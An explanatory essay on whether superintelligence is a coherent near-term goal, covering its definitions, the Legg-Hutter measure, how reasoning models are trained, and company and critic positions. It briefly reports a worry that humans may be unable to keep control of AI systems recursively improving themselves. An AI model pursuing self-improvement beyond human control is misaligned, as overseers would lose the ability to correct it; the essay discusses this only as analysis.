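# Is Superintelligence a Coherent Near-Term Goal, Given How Well Machines Reason Today?

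## What superintelligence and machine reasoning mean, and who is aiming at it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence, and people disagree about whether anybody has built AGI. Several large AI companies still say they are working towards superintelligence, and some of their leaders expect it in the near term, which here means within about five years. Critics reply that current systems still lack general reasoning, the ability to work out solutions to many kinds of unfamiliar problems, and that it makes little sense to aim past a level that no machine has reached.

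### What the definitions ask for

The idea is much older than the companies. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine would be better at it than its own designers. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

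The argument does not need the full definition, because a machine could start the same loop by beating people at designing AI, whether or not it beat them at medicine, law or poetry. Good also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain or about human thought. Today's developers have largely skipped that step and get their results from training on a very large scale. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

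In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He wanted this to cover social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. Most people now use the wording from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 definition allows for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and leaves open whether the superintelligence has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they perform worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

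The exclusion matters because others have since used organizations as the standard. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives an intuitive description of artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. A machine that outclassed every individual physicist would meet Bostrom's standard for physics, but to meet DeepMind's it would have to outclass something more like a national laboratory.

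Critics have long complained that the idea of superintelligence owes more to fiction than to engineering. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, traced the idea to Good and to a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, and argued that science fiction helped to motivate its revival in Bostrom's book. This history may well be right, but an idea's origins do not determine whether it is coherent.

AGI is defined more loosely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes an early definition that requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. The last requirement is close to what people in the present dispute call general reasoning.

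### Narrow and general systems

Machines have been better than people at particular things for decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; later programs that mastered Go and shogi; and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. None of them is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, takes in a board position and puts out a move, so you can't even ask it a question about chess.

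In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid that rates AI systems separately on performance and breadth. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" if it matches the 90th, "Virtuoso" if it matches the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, "Competent" is a somewhat harder test than matching a typical person. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the grid that lists AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems. It labels the cell for superhuman general systems "Artificial Superintelligence" and marks it "not yet achieved".

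Even the narrow ratings take some judgement. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) counts AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents* rates it "Virtuoso", perhaps because it lost one game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Systems in the general column are unlikely to be easier to rate than one that plays a board game with fixed rules and a winner.

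Language models, by contrast, were broad from the start but weak at most things, and they have improved since. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, as an example of flexible systems approaching expert performance. It also notes that many of the superhuman systems to date use methods very unlike human ones, which suggests that a machine can outdo people at a task without reasoning as they do.

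### How developers build and run a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Most current reasoning models go through two broad phases of training and then use a lot of computing power on each problem.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned many facts and patterns, but it does not reliably work through problems step by step.

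Much of that habit comes from reinforcement learning. In the older variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The newer variety uses tasks whose results a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correctness, the share of software tests passed and the validity of a proof as examples of training signals from such checks. It says reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning systems of 2024–2026 partly because these signals were available. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the main gain as no longer needing people to judge the answers.

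The model receives a question and writes a chain of steps and then an answer, and a checker returns a reward, often 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the rewards of several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and gets four right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. If all sixteen attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so the basic form of this method works only on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

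The checker usually looks only at the final answer, not at the steps that led to it. According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), the procedure reinforces any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer, including a muddled one that happened to come out right. So "reasoning" in the name of these models means writing steps that raise the chance of a correct result. The steps need not be sound, except in formal proofs, where a program can check every line.

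The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which makes it a convenient worked case. A first model, R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since extended to cover DeepSeek's work, the rewards came only from rules, which checked the accuracy of the answer and the format of the output. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly, and it mixed languages, chiefly English and Chinese. For the full R1 the company therefore alternated between imitation and reward:

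1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, again with rule-based rewards.
3. It had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept the best, mixed them with non-reasoning material (about 800,000 samples in all) and fine-tuned on the mixture.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning over all kinds of request, and this time added rewards based on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

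Once training ends, the remaining way to improve a model's answers is test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. *OPERA* (2026) traces the idea to chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, in which users got better answers by having a model write out its steps. Later methods let a model explore several branches and drop the bad ones, or sample many solutions and keep the most common answer or the one a checker rates highest. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so a model may spend an hour on a problem and retain nothing for the next user unless someone saves the text or trains on it. Developers often do train on it, as in DeepSeek's third step, but that is a new round of training, not continual learning, which would mean lasting improvement from experience after training has ended.

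Of the three abilities that Bostrom named in 1998 when defining superintelligence, general wisdom and social skill have no answers that a program can check, and scientific creativity has them only in part. Researchers are trying to extend the method, and *OPERA* mentions Writing-Zero, which applies it to creative writing. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of early 2026 found the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, natural science and autonomous operation, and continued failures at counting objects or reasoning about physical space. That unevenness may reflect which answers a program can check, though it may also reflect where companies chose to spend their money.

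### Who has adopted the goal

Genewein and colleagues observe that in a decade human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organizations. Some of them now aim beyond human level.

Safe Superintelligence is the purest case of a company aiming at superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Fortune, 2024). On its website, the company says superintelligence is "within reach" and promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The statement does not define superintelligence or give a test for whether the product is finished. It is also a recruitment notice, and it is better evidence of the founders' goals than of their ability to reach them.

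OpenAI turned to superintelligence in stages. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and matter much less, and Time quoted him as expecting "a long continuation" from there to superintelligence. A month later, in a blog post called "Reflections", he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term, and was starting to aim past it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In the same post, according to *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI’s work towards superintelligence* (2025), he hailed a new paradigm of models capable of complex reasoning. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes his later essay "The Gentle Singularity", in which he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Much of the criticism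 that this goal is premature starts from the fact that Altman had claimed to know how to build AGI, not to have built it.

Meta and Microsoft both set up teams with "superintelligence" in their names during 2025. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI for a 49% stake. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, now heads Meta Superintelligence Labs. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". A product that Meta can deliver to customers within the year is presumably a very capable assistant rather than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 to pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he described as focused on particular problems and tending towards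 single domains. On the definitions above, that sounds closer to AlphaFold's side of the grid.

Wang's own usage is much closer to Bostrom's. On 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's Claude model, Wang posted that "superintelligence is arriving". Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. He wrote that the models were clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his statement that what still keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field is "no longer intelligence", only domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation.

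In the post, Wang also warned about unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of it, but denied that the outcome was inevitable. He pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model as a sign of caution. One critic quoted by Common Dreams, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. According to Lichtenberg, Meta expected to spend $135–145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because of AI infrastructure.

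Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at the same company, holds nearly the opposite view. When an interviewer at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 asked him whether superintelligence would come in the near term, he answered, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that he granted that large language models are highly capable but said that outside narrow domains they mostly work as advanced information retrieval. Machines pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads, yet there are no domestic robots, and no car learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old does. Developers have millions of hours of recorded driving to imitate, but imitation alone has not been enough. He concluded that the field is "missing something big", probably a model of how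 the physical world behaves.

Robotaxis carry paying passengers in several cities, so his remark that we lack self-driving cars is too strong if taken literally, but his point about how much practice a machine needs still holds. He spoke before the mathematical results of late 2026, and he has a stake in the question as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

### Three questions

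Wang and LeCun agree that something is missing. Wang thinks it is know-how and infrastructure, which money and time can supply. LeCun thinks it is a part of intelligence itself, which more of the same approach will not produce. Their disagreement involves three questions that people on both sides tend to answer all at once.

**Is the goal well defined?** Safe Superintelligence, Zuckerberg and Suleyman all use the word "superintelligence", but they seem to mean different things by it. The law may soon need a definition too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent systems, and a regulator would have to be able to recognise such a system to enforce the ban.

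The critics' case rests on the premise that general reasoning must come before superintelligence, which people often take for granted. AlphaFold shows that a machine can be superhuman at something without general reasoning, but it does not follow that a machine could be superhuman at virtually everything without it.

**Can anyone reach superintelligence soon?** This is a separate question from whether the goal is coherent, because a coherent goal could still be fifty years away. The answer depends on how well current systems reason, whether more computing power or automated AI research would make up the shortfall, and how much to trust the people who predict when superintelligence will arrive.

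## Whether superintelligence can be defined well enough to be a goal

Most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people, and it is hard to decide which people and which tasks to use. The best-known attempt to avoid this problem is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It reviews dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, takes their common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that into a formula. Both men also helped write Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which relies on the formula for its theory.

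### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent here is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, so chess can be an environment, and so can guessing coin tosses or running a shop. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1 and write V for the total that an agent can expect to collect there. The score, written Υ (upsilon), adds up V over every environment that a computer could simulate, with a weight on each:

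Υ(agent) = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. Under their weighting, an agent that guesses 10 does better on average than one that guesses 58.

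Suppose only three environments exist: guessing the tosses of a biased coin, a game that rewards the player for each switch between two buttons, and chess. The values of K are invented and far smaller than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.

| Environment | K | Weight | V of a chess specialist | V of a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two buttons | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
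| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores about 0.001. The learner scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.6, or about 0.26, roughly 270 times as much. Legg and Hutter make the same comparison with Deep Blue, and rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

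That seems right as a judgement about generality, but it is less useful as a guide to superintelligence. Improving from 0.9 to 1 at coin-guessing raises the learner's score by 0.025, while learning to play perfect chess raises it by only 0.001. More generally, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment resembling medical research would surely need a much longer program, so a system could overtake every human expert in that environment and its score would hardly change.

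Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, mainly because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. To find that program, you would have to run all the shorter candidates, and some of them never stop. No general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop with the right output, so you can't be sure you have found the shortest one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the score only "asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value, but you can't tell how far off it still is.

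Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a large battery of tests and accept that it may miss some. If they defined randomness as passing the battery, somebody could build a patterned sequence that passed. An uncomputable definition may therefore be better than a computable one that people can game. Developers' practice of training models towards popular benchmarks supports this argument.

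A more damaging problem is that K depends on the programming language, or in the technical version on the choice of a universal Turing machine. In a language with chess as a built-in command, chess might have a K of 1 and the other two games 5 and 7. The specialist then scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.03, so the ranking reverses. Legg and Hutter knew this but expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that in the worst case AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under one universal Turing machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. Their construction puts most of the weight on an environment that never again rewards an agent once it departs from one arbitrary policy. They concluded that the score is "entirely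 subjective".

Although nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, there is no known principled way to choose the right one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to decision making in many environments, but rejects a step that comes before the choice of machine, the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

The scale also has no human score marked on it, so "far above human" doesn't correspond to any part of it. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would do very well, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as high. The formula does show that agents can be ordered consistently without mentioning people, but the companies have a different ordering in mind.

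### Levels of AGI, and DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

The alternative is to measure machines carefully against people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine existing definitions of AGI before proposing their grid of performance and breadth. They wanted to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it. They left out physical tasks but counted the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. They also replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels.

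People use the term AGI for systems across most of that grid. Two researchers who argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI were describing Level 1, "Emerging". Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Level 2, "Competent". The definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4, which Morris and colleagues have since renamed from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Unambiguous ratings would require a standard set of tasks, which nobody had in 2023. In 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* still criticized the lack of empirical grounding. It proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

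*From AGI to ASI*, which DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised, has to define both terms in its title. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level, although that level is harder to reach because it compares systems with skilled adults. The median human can't write software, so a system with no programming ability would match the median human at it but fall far short of the median programmer.

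They set a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually all tasks of human interest. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is at least 200,000 expert-years per problem. The system should also be about ten or more times faster, so it would have roughly a year to solve each one.

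The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because better tools let people do more and so change any standard based on human performance. Without this limit, the experts could even spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They rejected it, partly because it could set a much higher standard still and partly because people might take it to mean that humans had become obsolete.

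They use the Legg-Hutter score, without applying it literally, to argue that intelligence is a continuum with a theoretical endpoint, AIXI. A rough idea of where AGI and superintelligence lie on that continuum is then enough, in their view, to discuss routes from one to the other. They allow that the score could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict restriction would void many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. The theory is most solid for the set of all computable tasks, but nobody is trying to master that whole set.

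### What anyone could measure

Parts of DeepMind's bar are testable. Elapsed time is easy to record. If a whole field has failed for decades to find a checkable answer and a machine finds it, that is decent evidence that the machine beat a large group on that problem. Researchers could also pick a problem that a field solved between 2010 and 2020, give a system only what people knew in 2010, and see whether it gets as far in a year. But current models were trained on the later papers, so somebody would have to train a new one only on text from 2010 or earlier, and it would probably be weaker because it had less data.

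Most of this standard cannot be tested. The human side of the comparison is hypothetical, because nobody will employ 20,000 experts for a decade as the control group for one task, let alone for virtually all of them. There is also no list of the tasks of human interest. For many of the obvious candidates, such as governing a city well or writing a great novel, competent judges would disagree about how to rank the results.

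The speed requirement is also hard to reconcile with a limit that Genewein and colleagues themselves describe. Experiments on living organisms, economies and other complex systems run in real time unless someone can simulate those systems precisely enough. A medical trial that follows patients for ten years would take a superintelligence ten years too. Either such tasks are among the exceptions that "virtually all" permits, or the definition has to relax the factor of ten.

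It is much easier to show that a system falls short of superintelligence. Testers would only need to find a few broad areas in which it does worse than one competent professional, and they can do that with ordinary examinations and trials.

### The objection that nothing is general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, criticizes this whole way of setting goals. It argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. On its account, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people can't see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess by human standards, but the paper argues that he isn't good by any objective standard, because an ordinary computer can run a program that beats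 him easily.

From this they argue that the usual definitions fail, because a useful goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A definition that refers to human abilities is inconsistent if it also claims to be general. They use the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that a definition covering everything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's, is not feasible.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the sharpened form of the theorem, which concerns algorithms that search for the best input to an unknown function. Averaged over a finite set of functions, all such algorithms perform equally well if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. This second condition means that shuffling which input gets which value, for any function in the set, gives a function that is also in the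 set.

For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box 1, 2 or 3, and you open boxes until you find it. Whatever order you choose, you need two openings on average. Now suppose the prize is never in box 3 and is equally likely to be in box 1 or 2. The set of problems is no longer closed under shuffling, because shuffling the boxes could put the prize in box 3. Opening box 3 last is now better than opening it first, because it takes 1.5 openings on average instead of 2.5.

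The tasks that people care about look far more like the second case. A protein's shape depends on its sequence in a lawful way. If you randomly shuffled which shape goes with which sequence, the theorem would apply to the new problem just as it does to the original, but no biologist would be interested in solving it. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* argues that problem classes relevant in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation, and proves that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets. Even with only four inputs and two possible values, the 16 possible functions form 65,535 non-empty sets, of which only 31 are closed. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) likewise calls the theorem a potentially poor guide for restricted classes of problems, where structure may matter more than averages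 over all functions.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection in 2007 by pointing out that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, while their score does not. Their answer is slightly incomplete, because Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to some unequal distributions, roughly those in which every shuffled version of a problem is as likely as the original. But the Legg-Hutter weights don't meet this condition either, because a regular pattern has a shorter program than a scrambled one and so gets more weight.

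A simpler reason the theorem can't rule out superintelligence is that, where it applies, it applies to people too. Averaged over every possible shuffling, an expert does no better than someone who guesses at random. A machine could beat humans at everything they care about and still only match their average, by doing worse on scrambled problems that nobody will ever pose.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about resources is better. A system that devotes fixed resources to one task will usually beat a system that divides the same resources among many, and training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at each. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This may well be good engineering advice, but a superintelligence only has to beat people at protein folding, not the best specialised program. They also concede that a broad system might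 match the specialists by containing specialised parts. DeepMind's definition allows for such a system, and even for a collective of millions of instances.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, but neither matters much to a definition limited to tasks of human interest.

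### Speed of adaptation as a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. This is an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They add that this aim favours models that learn how the world behaves, which connects to LeCun's case against relying on language models.

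Speed of learning has advantages as a measure. A tester can invent a task and count the hours or examples that a system and people each need to reach a given standard. Developers can't easily prepare for a new task. But "any task humans can do" is no narrower than the scope of superintelligence. The system may be allowed time to learn each task first, and the proposal sets no limit on that time. The proposal also leaves "utility" undefined, on the grounds that the exact definition hardly affects the argument. It therefore gives no way to decide which tasks outside the human range count, much as DeepMind has no list of the tasks of human interest.

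The contrast with Legg and Hutter is also less sharp than Goldfeder and colleagues make it. They fault the 2007 definition for putting ability above adaptability, but under that definition an agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in. Its score counts the reward it collects while finding out, so a fast learner scores higher. Genewein and colleagues therefore note that AIXI should be compared with a whole training method, not a finished language model.

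### Vague or incoherent

A goal is incoherent if its conditions contradict each other or if nothing could ever count as reaching it. A machine that performs perfectly in every computable environment comes close to being such a goal, since no computer can run AIXI, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that it would make a poor target. A system would clearly meet DeepMind's standard, however, if it did ten years of every research field's work in one year, except for medical trials that take ten years, and ran businesses and wrote laws better than any group of people could. The chatbots of 2023 clearly fall short. Informed people would disagree about many systems in between, but they also disagree about who is "rich" or "healthy", and people pursue wealth and health without much confusion.

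In one respect, superintelligence is easier to define than AGI. When a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, the overall comparison depends on how one weights the tasks, and nobody agrees on the weights. This is a constant problem for AGI because capabilities are uneven. But a third agent in the toy example that collected 0.95, 0.8 and 1 in the three environments would beat both of the others whichever programming language one uses, because it would do at least as well as they do in every environment. Similarly, the weights matter less as a system comes closer to beating people at everything.

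How precisely superintelligence must be defined depends on what the definition is for. A laboratory can work toward a vague target if it can tell whether it is getting closer, and levels like those of Morris and colleagues are good enough for that. Safe Superintelligence will need a more precise definition before it can say that its one product is finished. The ban that Sanders and Casar have proposed needs an even more precise one, because it would have to take effect before anyone had finished building the system. In practice, the law would probably have to rely on a proxy such as the computing power used in training.

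## The argument that general reasoning has to come first

A goal can be clear enough to pursue and still be the wrong thing to pursue now. The case that superintelligence is premature usually has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would have to be able to reason generally.
2. Current systems can't.
3. Nobody knows how to give them the ability.
4. Aiming past general reasoning today therefore misdirects effort.

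Different people defend different steps, and some of them would reject each other's advice.

### Who argues for what

The opening premise follows from Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions, because much of what people do is work out unfamiliar problems.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus are more determined defenders of the claim that current systems can't reason generally. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* answers a Nature essay arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. They think the essay confuses doing well on tasks with being intelligent. They recall that in 1964 psychologists taught pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this with new pictures, but that didn't show they could reason flexibly about anything else.

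Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was noted in the input.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, but overconfidence is itself a fault in behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at. They also cite Legg and Hutter for what general intelligence originally meant, which is in some tension with their position because the Legg-Hutter score ignores inner workings too. Inner workings matter mostly for predicting what a system will do next, because a system that relies on shallow patterns is likely to fail when the patterns change.

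People inside the companies largely accept the premise too. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that today's training methods, even with test-time compute, are not enough to reach human-level AGI. They list continual learning, much longer memory and robust decision-making among the missing capabilities.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport focuses on the claim that nobody knows how to fill the gap. He imagines a scientist at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences to contain a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would ask why the speaker thinks anyone is about to clone one, and would laugh if the answer was that genetics is moving fast. Newport had just heard a long interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Newport complained that Yudkowsky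 went straight to the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it.

"Nobody knows how" is ambiguous in this comparison. The known obstacle with dinosaurs is that their DNA has decayed. AI researchers have plenty of candidate methods but don't know which, if any, will work. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book, where they describe the field as largely "flying blind". They write that minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or that further insights might be necessary.

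They expect researchers to overcome the remaining obstacles because researchers have done so before. Computers struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until a neural network called AlexNet made a large advance in 2012. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by 2020 GPT-3 could write passable news articles. But they list only obstacles that researchers overcame, and they say that one of these took decades. The list is much better evidence that researchers will overcome the remaining obstacles eventually than that they will do so within five years.

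### The complaint about misdirected effort

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the last step. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word gives an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. Vague goals lead to bad science, because an experimenter who hasn't said what would count as failure can read almost any result as progress. Researchers present choices that depend on values as purely technical, and the paper gives Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as one example. Money and luck can push a field towards goals with little merit. The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for. The people and disciplines that the tool will affect have little say in any of this.

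Some of these complaints have concrete examples. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reporting that the company's agreement with Microsoft defined it as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet the second definition with a very good product that nobody would call generally intelligent.

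All six traps seem to apply to superintelligence as well. But they don't support the advice that critics of superintelligence often draw from the argument, which is to get general reasoning working first. Human-level general reasoning is more or less what AGI means, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as a goal. They recommend replacing it with many specific goals and dividing computing power more evenly among them. They accept that a better account of AGI might avoid the traps but doubt it, partly because people value AGI as a single vision for the field and partly because the term is already so hyped.

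It is also unclear how much calling the goal "superintelligence" changes what laboratories work on. Laboratories pursuing either AGI or superintelligence would work on continual learning, memory and longer tasks this year. The complaint is stronger when it concerns money and attention, since a grander goal may draw funds away from other kinds of research.

### Parts of a system and stages in building it

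Superintelligence includes general reasoning by definition, but the definition describes the finished system. A bridge that can carry trains can also carry cars, and engineers don't have to build a car bridge first. The argument also depends on the premise that general reasoning will arrive as a separate milestone some time before superintelligence, which does not follow from the definition.

Chess is a useful precedent. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), also from Yudkowsky and Soares's online material, observes that there was no exact day on which computers began to play human-level chess, but that they were past that level by the time one could crush the world champion. Chess programs did pass through human strength, though, over a period of years.

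Genewein and colleagues appear to side with the critics, since their title runs from AGI to superintelligence in that order. They describe four routes between the two:

- Developers could keep scaling computing power, data and model size. The uncertainty is how much capability each increase would bring.
- Researchers could find a new paradigm, such as an architecture or training procedure quite unlike today's. Genewein and colleagues think this is close to impossible to forecast.
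- Many AGI systems could form a collective, either under central direction like a company or through something like a market, and the collective could be superintelligent although no member was.
- AI could improve AI. It might write better code and chip designs, produce better training data for its successors, or divide work among specialists and reinvest what that saves.

Developers can pursue the routes to superintelligence in parallel, and progress on one may speed up another. None of the routes requires AGI first. Developers already scale their models, look for new methods, run groups of agents and use AI to help with AI research. A company doing these things is working toward both AGI and superintelligence, and which it reaches first depends on how its systems improve.

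### Systems that are superhuman in patches

Suppose all intellectual work fell into ten equal fields, and a system beat every expert in five of them but did worse than the median person in the other five. It would not be an AGI under DeepMind's definition, because it wouldn't reach the median on most tasks. If it then improved to the median in one more field, it would qualify, and it would already be superhuman in five fields. Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects.

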